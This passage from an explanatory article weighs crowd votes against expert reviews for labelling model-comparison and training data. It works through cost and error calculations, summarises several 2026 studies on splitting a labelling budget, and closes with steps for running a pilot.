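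| $600 spent on | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Five crowd votes on 240 pairs | 201 right, 39 wrong | 98 right, 142 wrong |
| One expert review on 24 pairs | 22 right, 2 wrong | 22 right, 2 wrong |

On an easy pair, nine crowd votes are about as accurate as the expert and cost $4.50. On a hard pair, 49 votes cost $24.50, almost as much as the expert, and their majority would be right only 24% of the time.

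The developer wants to know how often the new model's answer is better, which the number of correct labels doesn't quite measure. Suppose it is really better in 60% of pairs. Labeling mistakes change the measured share, and the result from expert review varies a lot by chance because there are so few reviews. The table combines both problems into a typical error, the square root of the expected squared error.

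| Labels | Expected result | Typical error with $600 | Typical error with $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, easy pairs | 57% | 4.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Crowd, hard pairs | 48% | 12.3 points | 11.9 points |
| Expert, either kind | 58% | 10.3 points | 3.8 points |

On hard pairs, the crowd wrongly rates the old model as slightly better. Spending ten times as much barely reduces the crowd's error but cuts the expert's by almost two-thirds. Experts become the better choice once the budget exceeds about $400 for hard pairs and about $8,200 for easy ones.

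If the developer knows how accurate the crowd is on easy pairs, single votes are better still. One vote on each of 1,200 pairs would give 54% on average, which the developer can correct to (0.54 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 60%. The corrected figure has a standard error of 3.6 points, compared with 4.7 for five votes on 240 pairs. This assumes extra pairs are free. If each new pair cost about $2.30 to prepare, five votes per easy pair would be best, by the formula for the best K.

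Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, found a similar effect of budget size when they trained models that are now out of date. They priced a correct label at a notional $1 and a less reliable one from a small model at $0.10. Buying only cheap labels worked best with budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best between $256 and $512, and spending all or most of the money on correct labels worked best from about $1,000. They also found weak evidence that larger models need fewer labels, which would make correct labels worthwhile at smaller budgets. However, the cheap labels came from a model, and a crowd's mistakes may have different effects.

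### Spreading votes over a conversation

Three studies from 2026 seem to support different ways of dividing a budget, but the researchers wanted the labels for different purposes.

Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, used conversations in which three people had labelled the emotion in each utterance. A program saw some of the labels for one utterance and predicted how all three people would label the next. The researchers tested budgets averaging between 0.5 and 2.5 labels per utterance, and compared spreading the labels as evenly as possible with putting three on some utterances and none on the rest.

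Spreading gave better predictions in all 15 combinations of budget and dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. With an average of one vote per utterance, the program typically gave the actual labels a 41% higher probability on one dataset, 28% higher on another and 4% higher on the third.

This isn't surprising, because putting three votes on a third of the utterances left the program with no votes for the other two-thirds. The utterances already existed, so there was also no preparation cost to justify extra votes. Wen, Zhang and Tan say that their result is not a universal rule.

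In a separate test, the program predicted one person's label from the other two people's labels for the same utterance. The second label improved the prediction only 32–38% as much as the first. A second label was therefore useful, but much less useful than a first label on an unlabeled utterance.

### Comparing systems with a range of human opinion

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many ratings it takes to tell which of two systems is better. The researchers drew ratings at random from large datasets about unsafe, toxic or offensive text. One simulated system gave the same range of answers as people. The other was identical except that the researchers randomly changed 30% of its answers. They then looked for the smallest total number of ratings that reliably revealed the difference.

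| Material | Measure | Total ratings | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations rated for safety | Match with the most common label | 5,000 | 40 |
| Conversations rated for safety | Distance from the full range of labels | 1,000 | 100 |
| Comments rated for toxicity | Match with the most common label | 2,500 | 1 |
| Comments rated for toxicity | Distance from the full range of labels | 1,000 | 20 |

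Measuring how far a system's predictions are from the distribution of people's labels takes many votes per item, because the noise in those votes doesn't cancel out across items. Suppose 60% of people consider an answer unsafe, and a system correctly predicts 60%. If the developer asks one person, the observed share is either 0% or 100%, so the system appears to be off by an average of 48 percentage points. With 25 people, the average falls to about 8 points, and with 100 to about 4. Adding more items with one vote each would estimate the 48-point error more precisely but wouldn't reduce it.

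When the aim was to match the most common label, the best number of votes per item was one for the toxic comments and 40 for the conversations. The study therefore doesn't support using the same number of votes per item for every comparison of systems.

A thousand ratings at 100 per conversation also cover only ten conversations. That was enough in the simulation because the researchers damaged the weaker system's answers at random, so any ten conversations were likely to show the damage. But real systems often fail on particular subjects. If a new model gives bad advice only about medicines, a ten-conversation test may include none about medicines.

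Pandita and colleagues also found that the required budget rises when the same people rate many items. For matching the most common label on toxic comments, it rose from 500 ratings to 2,500 once the simulation accounted for the same annotators having judged whole batches of 20 comments. An annotator who is strict about everything shifts the result on every item in the batch, and giving her more items doesn't cancel that out. If annotators' general leanings have variance L and M people each give the same number of ratings, the variance of the average has an extra term, L/M. The developer can reduce this term only by hiring more people, which works even if the total number of ratings stays the same.

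### One vote or five

In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) simulated a study of how labels depend on features of a text, such as where it was published. With a budget of 500 votes, the typical error was 3.75 percentage points when 500 texts received one vote each and 8.24 points when 100 texts received five each.

This result does not clearly favor labeling more items, because the two designs measure different things. With one vote per text, the researchers estimated how a feature changes the chance that an individual picks a label. With five, they estimated how it changes the chance that the label wins the vote, and voting exaggerates differences. If 60% of individuals would choose one of two labels, that label wins a five-person vote about 68% of the time. Wang and Li warn against comparing the two errors directly.

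The variance formula gives an estimate of how the two designs would compare if the researchers had kept the share of votes for each label instead of only the winner, which is a fairer comparison. The annotator variance in the simulation was 12 times the item variance, so five votes on each of 100 texts would have given a typical error of about 4.3 points. One vote on each of 500 texts measured the same quantity with an error of 3.75 points. One vote per text is still slightly better when texts cost nothing, but most of the apparent gap comes from reducing five votes to one winning label.

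Developers who want to estimate a distribution of opinion need to decide which one they mean. They can estimate how often people judge answers unsafe overall by collecting one vote on each of many answers, but they need many votes on a particular answer to learn whether people are divided over it.

### Labels for training

For training, a single imperfect label per item is often enough, as in Stiennon and colleagues' project, because the model combines evidence from many items. A rough measure of a label's contribution is (2p − 1)², where p is the chance that the label is right. This measure is 1 for a perfect label and 0 for a coin toss.

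By this measure, 1,200 single votes on the easy pairs in the example are equivalent to 1,200 × 0.4² = 192 perfect labels. Five votes on each of 240 pairs are equivalent to 109, and 24 expert labels to 15. On hard pairs, the crowd's labels would train the model in the wrong direction.

*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) gives some indirect support for covering more items. The researchers trained search models on a fixed number of labels, each marking a passage as relevant to a query. The labels covered one passage for every query, two for half of the queries, three for a third, or four for a quarter. The top search results got worse as the labels covered fewer queries. But a language model produced the labels, and the extra labels for a query marked different passages, so the study didn't test repeated votes on the same item.

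The choice of items may matter as much as their number. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that generating answers is cheaper than having people judge them. A developer can therefore generate many more pairs than people could judge, and pay for judgments on only the most useful ones. The aim should be to improve the final model, not to estimate every preference accurately. For instance, ten votes could establish which of two strange answers is less bad, but this would be of little use if the model almost never writes such answers.

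### Sending some items to experts

A mixed plan makes sense when a collection contains both easy and hard items. Suppose 80% of the pairs in the example are easy and 20% are hard, and the developer can't tell them apart beforehand. A check that costs $0.50 per pair, such as a model that detects technical claims, flags 75% of the hard pairs and 10% of the easy ones. Flagged pairs go straight to an expert, and each of the others gets five crowd votes.

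The check flags 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 23% of pairs. The average cost per pair is

$0.50 + 0.77 × $2.50 + 0.23 × $25 = $8.18,

so $600 pays for about 73 pairs.

| Plan | Pairs | Correct labels | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five crowd votes | 240 | 180 | 75% | 41% |
| Check, then crowd or expert | 73 | 61 | 83% | 78% |
| One expert review | 24 | 22 | 90% | 90% |

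The mixed plan produces almost three times as many correct labels as expert review, and most of its labels on hard pairs are right. But it covers less than a third as many pairs as the crowd, because 70% of the budget goes to experts. If the check flagged the same number of pairs at random, accuracy would be 79%, so about half of the improvement over the crowd comes from choosing which pairs the experts see.

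Choosing items for extra attention doesn't always help. Wen, Zhang and Tan gave more votes to the utterances where a model predicted the largest benefit. On two datasets, this worked better than spreading votes evenly at all five budgets. On the third, it brought no significant benefit at any budget and did significantly worse at one. Simpler rules based on the program's uncertainty also sometimes made predictions worse. Mallen and Belrose found that, with a budget of $257, buying correct labels for the items on which a partly trained model was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, though that difference is within the margin of error.

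To measure an average, the developer can collect trusted labels for a random sample and calculate

corrected average = average cheap label on all items + average of (trusted label − cheap label) in the sample.

Wang and Li tested two versions of this correction with language models as the cheap source. The more elaborate version used a small statistical model to learn how the language model's labels differed from people's. On news reports about protests, this version reduced the typical error to between 4.1 and 4.3 points, from 5.2 points with 450 human labels alone. Keeping the language model's probabilities for each label worked better than keeping only its top choice. On hate speech, the simple version in the formula gave worse results than human labels alone with two of the three language models.

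The correction needs cheap labels that usually match the trusted ones. On the hard pairs in the example, the crowd's majority would disagree with the expert 57% of the time, so the corrected average would be less precise than the average of the expert labels alone.

### Running a pilot

Most of the numbers in these calculations are unknown at the start of a project. A pilot can measure them by having crowdworkers and experts judge the same small sample.

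1. Draw 60 items at random from the real material. Don't choose clear or interesting examples, because they would give misleading error rates.
2. Have five crowdworkers and two experts judge each item separately, and record how long everyone takes. Ask a third expert to settle the experts' disagreements.
3. Calculate the two variances from the crowd's votes. For yes-or-no questions, let s be the share of "yes" votes on an item. Then R is the average of s(1 − s) × K/(K − 1), and I is the variance of s across items minus R/K. If R is 0.20 and the shares have a variance of 0.09, then I = 0.09 − 0.20/5 = 0.05 and the ratio is 4.
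4. Compare the majority of one, three and five crowd votes with the experts' final labels, separately for each kind of item.
5. Run any planned check on the same items, and count how many of the crowd's mistakes it flags and how many correct labels it flags by accident.
6. Work out what each plan would produce with the full budget, and choose the one that best serves the purpose of the labels.

If the crowd's answers get closer to the experts' as votes are added, it is reasonable to buy more votes. If accuracy stays level or falls, the workers are probably making the same mistake, and the money should go to clearer instructions or experts. If the experts rarely agree with each other, the developer should find out whether the question is unclear or a matter of taste before spending more.

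At the prices in the example, the pilot would cost about $3,400, including the third expert's reviews. That would be sensible for a $40,000 project but impossible on a $600 budget. A developer with that little money could judge 20 items themselves and compare the results with a few crowd votes.

Sixty items are enough to distinguish a crowd that is right 84% of the time from one that is right 41%, but not to distinguish 84% from 90%. If only a fifth of the items are hard, the sample will contain about 12 hard ones, so the developer may need to add more and analyse them separately. The estimate of how many items need expert review will also be uncertain, which is a good reason to leave a buffer, as Lin and colleagues advise.

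The developer doesn't need to find the exact optimum. In the example with a variance ratio of 4, choosing three votes instead of two raised the variance by only 4%. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for dividing a budget between demonstrations and feedback for reinforcement learning. Many splits came within 2–10% of the best result, and the range of good splits was wider for larger models. Splits that worked well on small models also worked on large ones, so a developer can test a few on a small model before paying for the full set of labels.
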